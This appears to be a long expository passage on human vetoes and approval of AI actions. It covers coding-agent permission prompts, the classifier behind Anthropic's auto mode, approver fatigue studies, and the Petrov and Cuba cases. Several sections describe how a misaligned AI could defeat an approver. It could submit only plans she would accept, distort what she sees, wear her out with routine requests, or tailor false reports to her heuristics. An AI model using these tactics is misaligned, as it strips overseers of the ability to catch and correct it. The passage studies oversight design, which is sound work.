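None of this predicts what an AI will do. Trying to weaken a veto takes effort and may provoke a harsher response, so an AI may do better by complying. The less often people veto its plans, the less it gains from weakening the veto. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges that researchers disagree about how many systems hold goals in this settled way.

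The argument doesn't apply to an AI that expects the veto to correct its mistakes. Suppose a veto still leaves the AI 100 worse off when its plan was good, but 1000 better off when the plan was a mistake. The AI then benefits on average from the veto if more than one veto in eleven stops a mistake. An AI that thinks it makes no mistakes loses this reason to accept the veto, much as an AI that has finished learning loses its reason to defer.

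Fewer refusals can therefore be a good or a bad sign. *The Veto Variable* calls the change trust if the engineer refuses less often because she has seen the AI's real record, and capture if she does so because the AI has distorted what she sees. If she can no longer evaluate what the AI does, the paper counts any fall in refusals as capture, because she can't make an informed decision to trust the AI.

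### What a veto is worth against three proposers

The first case is an AI that is aligned and right, meaning that it aims at what the engineer wants and its plans achieve it. None of its proposals is catastrophic, so a veto meant to catch errors can only do harm. In the earlier example, where a sound plan gains 1, an engineer who wrongly refuses one plan in ten loses an average of 0.1 per proposal, plus the burden of answering. Her approval may still be worth having for legitimacy or accountability.

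The approver's review can add much more when the AI is aligned but sometimes mistaken. Its mistakes aren't chosen to get past her, and it will help her find them by running the most informative tests and telling her where it is unsure. If one proposal in a hundred is catastrophic and she catches nine in ten of those, her veto is worth the 8.90 per proposal calculated earlier. The veto is worth less if she knows only what the AI has told her, because an honest AI that has misread a sensor will repeat the error in its report to her.

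A strategically misaligned AI chooses proposals that it expects the approving engineer to accept. Suppose it has 100 harmful plans available and she would recognise 90 of them as harmful. If the AI proposed these plans at random by mistake, she would stop nine in ten. The misaligned AI doesn't submit the 90, so she never refuses anything and her measured catch rate is zero.

Her veto may still prevent a lot of harm. If the most harmful of the 100 plans would do 1000 units of harm and the most harmful of the ten she can't recognise would do 200, she has prevented 800 units without refusing anything. If one of those ten would also do 1000, she has prevented nothing. How much she helps depends on how many bad plans she can recognise if the AI is mistaken, but on how harmful the worst plan she can't recognise is if the AI is misaligned. Training her to recognise five more plans will certainly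 help with mistakes, but it will help against the misaligned AI only if the five include the worst plan she had been missing.

| Proposer | Which harmful plans reach her | What her veto is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned and right | None | −0.1 per proposal, before the burden of asking |
| Aligned but mistaken | A random selection | 8.90 per proposal if she catches 90 percent |
| Strategically misaligned | Only those she would approve | 800 or nothing in this example |

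A designer usually doesn't know which of these AIs the engineer will face. If the AI is aligned and right, the engineer's false refusals lose 0.1 per proposal, so preventing a single loss of 800 offsets the false refusals over 8,000 such proposals, ignoring the burden of asking. That favours keeping the veto even if misalignment is unlikely, provided she can recognise the worst plans.

An approver can't tell from her approval record whether an AI is always right or submits only what she will accept, because she would approve all or nearly all of its proposals in either case. She learns more from evidence that the AI didn't select, such as a test designed and run by someone else, or a second opinion on what happens if she refuses.

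## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. The developer may have to approve dozens or hundreds of its actions a day, most of them trivial. These requests are very unlike a permanent cut-off on a power grid, but they show how people treat an approval step once it has become routine.

A permission prompt shows the developer an action the agent proposes and waits for a yes or no. In the version *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes, the agent can read files and logs freely and edit files inside the user's project without asking. It must always ask before writing anywhere else, because files there might contain its own permission settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before it ran a command, edited a file or read anything outside the folder it started in, according to *The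 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026).

A permission prompt may not tell the user what she is agreeing to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, some of them among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever that script contains.

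### From prompts to a classifier

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove they are careless, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect approver would approve 99.9 percent of prompts. But by June 2026, 48 percent of command-line users had written rules that let practically any command run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

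In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans. In this mode a second language model, the classifier, does most of the approving. By November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes how auto mode handles approvals. Reading files and editing the project need no approval. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it reconsiders, this time reasoning through the decision. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent resumes asking the human for permission.

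The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed those so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. This is stricter than limiting how much a persuasive AI may write to its approver. It would be hard to do the same for the grid engineer, who needs somebody to explain what the switching commands would do.

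### The August study

To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers blocked 143 of these commands and the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and the tester alone blocked 6, which fixes the rest of the table:

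| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The catch rates are 13.6 percent for the testers and 89.0 percent for the classifier. Even if careful developers at work did several times better than the testers, they would still be far behind the classifier.

People working on their own code would probably do better than the testers, for whom a mistake could not have destroyed anything they cared about. But people who know they are being evaluated may also pay more attention than usual. The study doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they did so about 3 percent of the time, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts, they were between four and five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command, so their answers carried some information,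 but not much.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Fatigue probably explains the difference, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts before seeing theirs may have been clicking quickly from the start.

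Anthropic's figures from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, and a language model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred one of them. The gap could also arise solely because the system flagged more sessions in auto mode. For example, if it flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, and each group included 10 harmful sessions, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

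Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for review). The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe. He points out that auto mode's classifier still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, especially about attacks hidden in material the agent reads. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious package when a project's instructions tell it to.

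### What the classifier misses

The classifier does worse on real mistakes by agents. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 cases from its staff's sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17 percent of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. It also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data. In return, it blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary actions.

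Anthropic has since improved the classifier. Its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent on synthetic dangerous actions that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, used to attack it. Other researchers tested automated permission systems with deliberately ambiguous requests, in a test called AmPermBench, and found that the systems let some unauthorised actions through.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request). The agent then overwrites the project's shared history, and the classifier treats the request as permission. The user knows what she meant, which is private information in the sense used in the off-switch papers. Her answer to a question such as "Did you want me to overwrite the shared history?" would give the classifier that information.

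The August testers had little private information of this kind, because the tasks weren't theirs. They could only recognise that a command was dangerous, which the classifier does better. The study therefore leaves out much of what a real user could contribute.

### Adding the human to the classifier

Suppose an organisation keeps the classifier and also has a person approve every command. If the two make mistakes independently, a dangerous command gets through only when both miss it. The combined catch rate is

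1 − (1 − a)(1 − h)

where a is the classifier's catch rate and h is the person's. With the August figures, that is 1 − 0.110 × 0.864, or 90.5 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone.

Together, the testers and the classifier blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. If the cases were independent of one another, a shortfall that large would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

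A second approver is worth only what she catches among the first one's misses. Here that was 5 percent, well below the 13.6 percent she caught overall. The difference matters less if she is poor at everything, but it matters a great deal for a better approver:

| The person's catch rate | Combined catch rate if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|
| 5% | 89.5% |
| 13.6% | 90.5% |
| 60% | 95.6% |
| 90% | 98.9% |

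An organisation that hired the 90 percent approver might not get the result in the last row. If she caught only half of what the classifier missed, the combined rate would be 94.5 percent. She would also refuse some harmless commands that the classifier had allowed.

She may become less careful once she knows the classifier has already checked the command. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, and people can take the absence of a warning as a recommendation. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) recounts a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which an automated aid sometimes failed to give a warning. People with the aid missed 41 percent of the events, compared with 3 percent for people without it. The August testers worked without a classifier, so even their 6 extra catches may be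 more than people would make after a machine had passed the command.

### Fatigue and rarity

People can do much better than the August testers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an independent, preregistered experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94 percent of the actions the task required.

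Part of the difference from 13.6 percent is probably due to how common the bad actions were. People who find a problem in two requests out of five keep looking, whereas the August testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones. Yan's participants also read descriptions in plain language and made only 18 decisions. The overreach was also often mild. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and may have been glad it did, but only a fifth let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

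Yan's second group got fewer prompts, which could reduce fatigue. A language model screened the actions first and passed on only ten, including all seven that overreached. The group blocked 53.9 percent of the overreaching actions, no more than the group that saw every action. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, so perhaps nobody had time to get tired.

A third group tried pre-authorisation, setting rules in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach, but they felt about as much in control as the other two groups.

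In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, most of whom answered questions about permission prompts. Of those who did, about 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 21 percent said they approved by default, and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. But 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee said he skipped prompts because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". All of this is self-reported, so it may overstate how careful people are.

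Asking for more approvals can therefore reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that sending her every risky action can be worse than sending her a selection. As a rough estimate from the August rates, people would stop an average of 1.7 out of ten dangerous commands early in a session, but 0.5 if the same ten came after 50 harmless prompts.

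A misaligned AI could exploit an approver's fatigue by asking for permission fifty times before proposing something harmful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that deliberately wear approvers out or give them harmless-looking summaries. An organisation can measure its approvers' fatigue by planting known errors among the real requests, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests, and can move people to other tasks before their catch rate falls.

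### Plans and single commands

When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time, thirteen times as often as they reject a single command. This suggests that people read plans, but the rate doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous ones. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers another design, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the rejected plans were dangerous.

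A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the developer can compare with what she wants. She sees it before the work starts, when changing direction is easy. A request to approve a command comes during the work and shows a technical step whose purpose she may have to guess. If the developer mainly contributes her values, it is better to ask her to approve the plan than the commands.

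Habit can still affect people when they make larger decisions. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests from coding agents. Reviewers approved 28 percent in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42 percent in the latest, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Some of the extra approval may have been deserved because the agents' code had improved, but the study had no direct measure of its quality.

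Approving the plan also can't replace checking the commands. "Clean up old branches" is a reasonable plan, but an agent at Anthropic responded to it by trying to delete branches on the shared server. The two checks can be combined. On the grid, the engineer could decide whether any region may lose its connection permanently, and separate software could compare each switching command with her decision. That would leave her the question about values and spare her the tedious checking. But the software would have to recognise a permanent cut-off even when it was spread across forty operations that each looked harmless.

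### Whether a refusal stops the action

In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusing permission prevents an agent from acting. They gave three language models retail tasks such as cancelling an order, and ran each of 100 cases twice per model, once with approval and once with a refusal. The models carried out none of the 300 refused actions. They also failed to complete 7 of the 300 approved actions, sometimes because they asked for the same approval again.

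The software around the models was less reliable. Deng and colleagues examined publicly shared workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting AI models to email, social media and other services. In 59 of them, they could compare what happened after "Approve" with what happened after "Reject". Four carried out the action either way. Three sent a customer a reply, queued a video or published a post without checking which button the person had pressed. The fourth followed its rejection path correctly and then recorded the status as "Approved".

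An approver using any of those four workflows has a catch rate of zero, however good her judgement is. She might never find out, because the screen still accepts her refusal.

The approver may also be unable to withdraw her approval. With Agno, a framework for building agents, Deng and colleagues approved a bank transfer, then withdrew the approval and authorised a different one. The software made the first transfer anyway in all four runs with each model. They also approved a transfer only on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, and the software still made the transfer. Other frameworks failed to carry out approved actions. One dropped half of them after certain pauses, which would be dangerous on the grid if the dropped action was the one that would have stopped the cascade.

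Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to reveal faults, and nothing real was at stake, so the rate of 4 in 59 can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. The result does show that an organisation should test the refusal button as carefully as it tests the AI.

A refusal can also work as designed and still cover too little. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. When someone refuses a command, the agent may look for another way to reach the same result, which is helpful if the person disliked the method. But if the engineer refuses to cut off the north permanently, her refusal has to rule out every sequence of commands that would do so.

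### From routine commands to a rare decision

An engineer who receives one flagged request a year won't be tired of them. She knows it matters and can spend an hour on it if the cascade allows. The fall from 17 to 5 percent is therefore weak evidence of how she would respond, unless the request arrives on the same screen and in the same format as hundreds of routine ones. In that case, she may approve it before noticing it is different.

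The engineer's main difficulty is predicting how the grid will behave, which even the 17 percent does not measure. The August commands were clearly dangerous, so a competent tester who read them could have refused them. The engineer can read every word of a proposed cut-off and still be unable to tell whether it is safe or disastrous. More time and attention would help her find a wrong region or a stale reading, but would not help her make that prediction.

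The classifier's success doesn't transfer easily either. Anthropic could list the kinds of harm it should block, such as deleting shared data, and test it on thousands of examples, but nobody has examples of most flagged actions. The classifier's settings also suit routine work. The quick first stage alone misses only 6.6 percent of real cases of overreach but blocks 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. The second stage reduces these interruptions but misses more overreach.

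That trade is bad for catastrophic actions. In the earlier example, one proposal in a hundred is catastrophic and loses 1000, while each sound proposal gains 1. If the same error rates applied there, the formula for the value of a veto would give 8.30 per proposal for the full classifier, less than the 9.01 from refusing everything. The first stage alone would be worth 9.26. An approver with the August testers' catch rate who refused 3 percent of sound proposals would be worth 1.33.

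Anthropic still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The August study can't confirm or refute that advice, because it didn't test people who knew the systems they were protecting and had been warned that the decision was important. Such a person may catch mistakes about consent that the classifier misses, if she knows what she wants and what her system is for. Where the law requires a human reviewer, an organisation could at least ask her about the plan before she has answered fifty other prompts.

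## Stanislav Petrov and the false missile alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, had a few minutes to decide whether to believe it. Unlike the testers in Anthropic's study, who could have spotted a dangerous command by reading it, Petrov couldn't check the report just by reading it.

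### What happened that night

Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the control centre near Moscow for the Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a screen showed the word "launch". Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system went on to report five missiles and rated the alert's reliability "highest".

Petrov's job was to verify such warnings and report them. According to Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, he reported to the warning system's headquarters, which reported to the general staff, which would consult the Soviet leader about retaliating. Under the rules, he had to go by the computer readouts. He told the BBC that nobody would have criticised him for passing the alarm on, so he also had a selfish reason to do it.

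Petrov had few ways to check the alarm, and accounts differ about what those checks showed. Chatham House writes that readings from other satellites matched the warning and that poor weather prevented a visual check. The BBC reports that a separate group of operators told him they had registered no missiles. Their report would be reassuring only if they could have detected a real launch.

Ground radar had also shown nothing, and Petrov trusted it more than the satellites, according to an Associated Press interview in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). But *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) estimates that the radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning of an attack, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. The radars would therefore have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Petrov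 made up his mind in under five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on an interview he gave the journalist David Hoffman. The radars' failure to detect missiles by then was almost no evidence either way.

In some accounts, Petrov kept the alarm to himself. The BBC article first says he decided not to report it, but later describes him phoning army headquarters to report a malfunction. He also told the Associated Press that he had reported the information as false. The general staff may already have known about the alarm. In Hoffman's account, an alert had gone to them automatically, and Forden and colleagues think this possible because officers there seem to have been calling Petrov for more information. If so, Petrov was telling them that an alarm they already knew about was false.

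Petrov also gave differing accounts of his motives. He told TIME in 2015, in an interview reposted by the AI Incident Database, that he hadn't wanted to be responsible for starting a third world war. In the Associated Press interview the same year, he said he'd had no time to think about that and had only considered how reliable the computer was. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s, and most of the details come from his own memory.

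The likely cause was sunlight. Forden and colleagues calculate that the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km above the earth and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle. Soviet engineers had chosen this angle to keep reflected sunlight out of the sensors. But near the autumn equinox the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight into the sensors. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, reports that the alarm was later attributed to software that couldn't handle such reflections. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that other satellites gave the same warning, because the alignment depended on each satellite's position.

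Petrov's superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him over paperwork, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. He believed that investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat so that nobody would have to admit the system was faulty. Even an approver who gets the answer right can become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure.

### Doubting the alarm without explaining it

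Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because an attack with five missiles made no sense. His superiors had told him repeatedly that the United States would open a war with a massive strike. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* quotes him as saying, "You can do little damage with just five missiles."

Petrov also knew that the system was new and unreliable. It had been on combat duty only since 1982, and Podvig found that only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, had worked for more than 100 days. Petrov was an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. The "highest" reliability rating made him more suspicious, because the alert had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that a real alert could have passed them all under those conditions.

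Petrov only had to judge whether a false alarm was a better explanation than an attack, and he could do that without knowing how the equinox and clouds had contributed to the error.

Bayes' rule can be used to estimate the chance that an alarm means a real attack. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, and the system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 quiet night in 1,000. In ten million nights there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. So when an alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is 99 in about 10,100, or roughly 1 percent.

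Now suppose a salvo this small is 20 times more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack. For example, it might appear in 80 percent of false alarms but only 4 percent of attacks. That leaves about 4 real attacks and 8,000 false alarms, so the chance of attack falls to about 0.05 percent.

The calculation can also include Petrov's other reasons. If the system was so new that it gave a false alarm on 1 night in 100, the probability of a real attack would be about 0.005 percent. If the radars would have detected 95 percent of real attacks by the twentieth minute, the lack of a detection by then would make an attack about 20 times less likely again, but Petrov had decided long before that.

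These figures are far from the 50-50 chance that Petrov himself gave in several interviews. The difference could come from how likely he thought an attack was before the siren sounded:

| Chance of an attack that night | After the alarm | After noticing the small salvo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 in 50 | 95% | 50% |

To reach 50-50 after accounting for the small salvo, he would have had to start from a 2 percent chance of nuclear war that night. That is very high, though Soviet leaders did fear a surprise attack that autumn. He may also have said 50-50 only to mean that he didn't know. Either way, the clue he used changed the odds by a factor of 20, and whether that was enough depended on a starting probability that nobody could measure.

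### When such a veto works

Petrov's refusal was useful because he took into account that nobody was likely to start a war with five missiles, whereas the satellite system only detected launches. Chatham House points out that programmers could build in factors like the number of missiles. An AI with all of Petrov's information would already have allowed for that number. If it reported a 1 percent chance of attack and Petrov divided the odds by 20 because the salvo was small, he would count the same evidence twice and arrive at 0.05 percent instead of the correct 1 percent. His observations would be what the off-switch papers call redundant.

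Petrov could still help if the AI knew that the size of the salvo mattered but had failed to take it into account. He would have to ask whether it had done so and have some reason to doubt the answer.

If Petrov had wrongly dismissed a real attack, the Soviet Union would still have had options. Radar could have confirmed the attack some minutes later. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, argues that the Soviet military was apparently confident that enough forces would survive a small attack to retaliate. The small salvo therefore made the alarm less believable and reduced the danger of dismissing a real attack. Petrov felt less secure at the time. He told the BBC he knew that "nobody would be able to correct my mistake", which was true for the people five warheads would have hit.

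A refusal can still be reversible when the AI knows more than the approver. But an aligned AI would also know that waiting for the radars carried little risk, so it would suggest waiting. It would ask for immediate action mainly when it thought delay was dangerous, so the approver would mostly face decisions in which refusing was risky, as the engineer does when a cascade of failures is spreading across her grid.

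Finally, the false alarm came from reflected sunlight, not from an attempt to deceive Petrov. A misaligned AI with the goal of getting him to confirm an attack, and with information that he distrusted small salvos, would report five hundred missiles. It might also rate its reliability slightly below the maximum. Petrov's background knowledge would then mislead him. With the illustrative figures above, 96 percent of real attacks and 20 percent of false alarms involve a large salvo, so he would put the chance of an attack at about 4.5 percent, roughly ninety times higher than for five missiles.

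Something similar happened by accident in the United States on 9 November 1979. According to Forden, someone had put a training tape into the computer running the warning programs, and displays at command posts showed a massive Soviet strike. A rule of distrusting small attacks would not have helped, because this one appeared large. Officers checked the raw satellite data and the radars, found no sign of missiles and cancelled the alert within minutes. They did the same in June 1980, when a faulty chip made the displays jump from two missiles to none to 200.

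An independent sensor can therefore catch an AI that knows all the approver's reasoning, provided the AI can't alter what the sensor shows, but it can't settle every case. RAND warns that some events could look like a genuine launch on both satellites and radar, such as the launch of an American intercontinental missile carrying a conventional weapon. Both sensors would correctly detect a missile launch, but the approver would also need to know what the missile was carrying, and the AI might know that better than she did.

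### How much depended on Petrov

Petrov's job was to pass on warnings, not to approve a nuclear strike, which only people far above him could order. His case is therefore closer to an engineer telling her manager that a sensor is broken than to one vetoing a permanent cut-off. It supports human checks on the evidence behind a proposal more directly than it supports human approval of the proposal itself.

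People above Petrov might also have stopped a response. Retired Russian general Vladimir Dvorkin told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation in any case. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a Russian procedure in which a satellite warning probably needs confirmation at two higher command posts, but might skip this step if it shows enough launches. If the same was true in 1983, a false alarm showing hundreds of missiles would have gone through fewer human checks than one showing five.

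Historians disagree about what the Soviet Union would have done with a confirmed warning. Blair (2014) writes that it had followed the United States in adopting launch-on-warning, or firing before the enemy's missiles land. Podvig argues that this was never its primary plan. He notes that the satellites couldn't see launches from submarines and the radar network had gaps, which would be odd in a system meant to trigger a launch by itself. These limits seem a good reason to doubt that five reported missiles would have led straight to war. They are weaker evidence about how frightened leaders would have responded to a warning of five hundred, and Forden thinks they might have launched by mistake.

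Petrov's report could matter even if it was unlikely to trigger a Soviet launch. Suppose only one confirmed false alarm in 100 would have led to nuclear war. If the chance that the attack was real was 0.05 percent, confirming it made sense only if dismissing a real five-missile attack was at least about 20 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. At Petrov's own estimate of 50-50, confirming made sense if dismissing a real attack was at least a hundredth as bad. The good outcome doesn't settle whether he was right to refuse, because that depends heavily on which probability one accepts.

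The outcome also doesn't show how good people are at this kind of judgement. No American attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at the screen would have had a perfect record. Petrov was covering for a sick colleague that night, and he believed that the other officers, who were professional soldiers without his civilian education, would have reported an attack. If he was right, the result depended as much on who was on duty as on having a human check.

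Other operators have trusted a machine that was wrong, but people can also make fatal mistakes without being misled by a machine. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before the false alarm, Soviet ground controllers mistook a Korean airliner for an American spy plane. According to Chatham House, the fighter pilot following it reported flashing lights, but this raised no concern on the ground. He received the order to fire, and all 269 people on the airliner died.

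## Leaders and experts: Cuba 1962, swine flu 1976, Challenger 1986

Petrov had to decide whether to believe a machine, but leaders more often have to decide whether to believe people who know a subject far better than they do. In October 1962 President Kennedy rejected his generals' plan to bomb Cuba. In March 1976 President Ford accepted his medical advisers' plan to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. In January 1986 senior NASA officials approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger without learning that engineers at the company that built its boosters had advised against launching.

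### Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs

In mid-October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. On 19 October Kennedy discussed them with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, and recorded the meeting. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) includes the transcript.

The Chiefs wanted a massive air strike without warning. Some also wanted an invasion, which their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, resisted. Kennedy was leaning toward a naval blockade to stop more weapons from arriving. The air force chief, Curtis LeMay, told him a blockade would "lead right into war".

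Kennedy worried most about West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. He expected that if he bombed Cuba, the Soviet Union would seize the city and he could respond only with nuclear weapons. LeMay expected no reprisal as long as the United States made clear that it would fight for Berlin. Taylor expected the Soviets to do something to save face, but less than Kennedy feared.

People can disagree about a plan like this even if they agree on the forecast. Suppose Kennedy and LeMay had both accepted these invented odds:

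| Option | Chance that the missiles stay | Chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Air strike | 10% | 5% |
| Blockade | 50% | 2% |

If nuclear war is W times as bad as leaving the missiles in Cuba, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.05W for the strike and 0.5 + 0.02W for the blockade. The strike is better only if W is below about 13, so it is the better choice for someone who puts W at 10 but not for someone who puts it at 100. Like the biopsy patient's threshold, W depends on a person's values, so no forecaster can settle it.

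Kennedy seems to have given the missiles less weight than LeMay did. He said that Soviet submarines and long-range missiles could already devastate American cities, so the missiles in Cuba added to the danger but didn't create it. Later that day his brother Robert, the attorney general, raised a moral objection that no forecast of the outcome could have resolved. He told other advisers that a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor was "not in our traditions".

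But Kennedy's values alone can't explain his choice. LeMay predicted that the blockade would cause a war and an air strike would not. If Kennedy had believed him, a greater fear of nuclear war would have been a reason to bomb. Kennedy also had to reject LeMay's forecast, and there is little sign that Kennedy's own was better. He thought the Soviets would probably answer a blockade of Cuba with a blockade of Berlin, but they never did.

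The evening before, he had met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and had found the Soviet side so far from reality that he thought nobody could tell how they would respond. That gave him a reason to distrust anyone who sounded sure, even though he couldn't predict the response himself.

The Chiefs' advice also covered only part of the decision. They repeatedly said they were speaking from a military point of view, and Taylor admitted they had never settled their position on the political side. LeMay was even wrong about a military fact when he warned that a blockade would give the Soviets time to hide their mobile missiles in the woods. Naftali and Zelikow note that the missiles were far too large for that, though American officials took a few more days to realise it.

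Kennedy had more power than an approver with only a veto. If the Chiefs' plan had been the only one, refusing it would have meant doing nothing, and he had already told them that "we've got to do something". He might have approved the strike, much as voters accept a large budget when the default is worse. He could refuse the strike because other advisers, including Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, supported a blockade. Several civilians preferred the strike, so he was choosing between two plans that each had experienced supporters.

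On 22 October Kennedy announced the blockade, which he called a quarantine. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

### What nobody in the room knew

Soviet nuclear warheads had been in Cuba since 4 October, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), and American intelligence never detected them while they were there. Some were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have used against an invasion. The Archive describes a Soviet plan for 80 cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles. Khrushchev added six nuclear bombs and 12 Luna rocket launchers with 12 nuclear warheads. McNamara said in the Los Angeles Times (1992) that the Luna warheads had a yield of 6 to 12 kilotons. Experts on the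 crisis told the newspaper they hadn't known about these weapons until the Soviet side disclosed them that year.

The Atomic Heritage Foundation puts the number of Soviet soldiers in Cuba at 41,902, most of them in civilian clothes and posing as agricultural specialists. Heitchue (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that American intelligence missed both the troops and the tactical nuclear weapons.

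In documents published by the National Security Archive (2012), the Pentagon forecast 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days of an invasion, even if nobody used nuclear weapons. By 2 November the Americans had spotted at least one Luna launcher. That day Taylor told Kennedy that the invasion plans were "adequate and feasible" as long as nobody used battlefield nuclear weapons.

These facts make Kennedy's choice look wise, but he didn't know them either, so they can't show that he judged the situation better than the Chiefs did on 19 October. The blockade also had a hidden danger, because Soviet submarines in the area carried nuclear torpedoes. Heitchue lists the torpedoes among the intelligence failures too.

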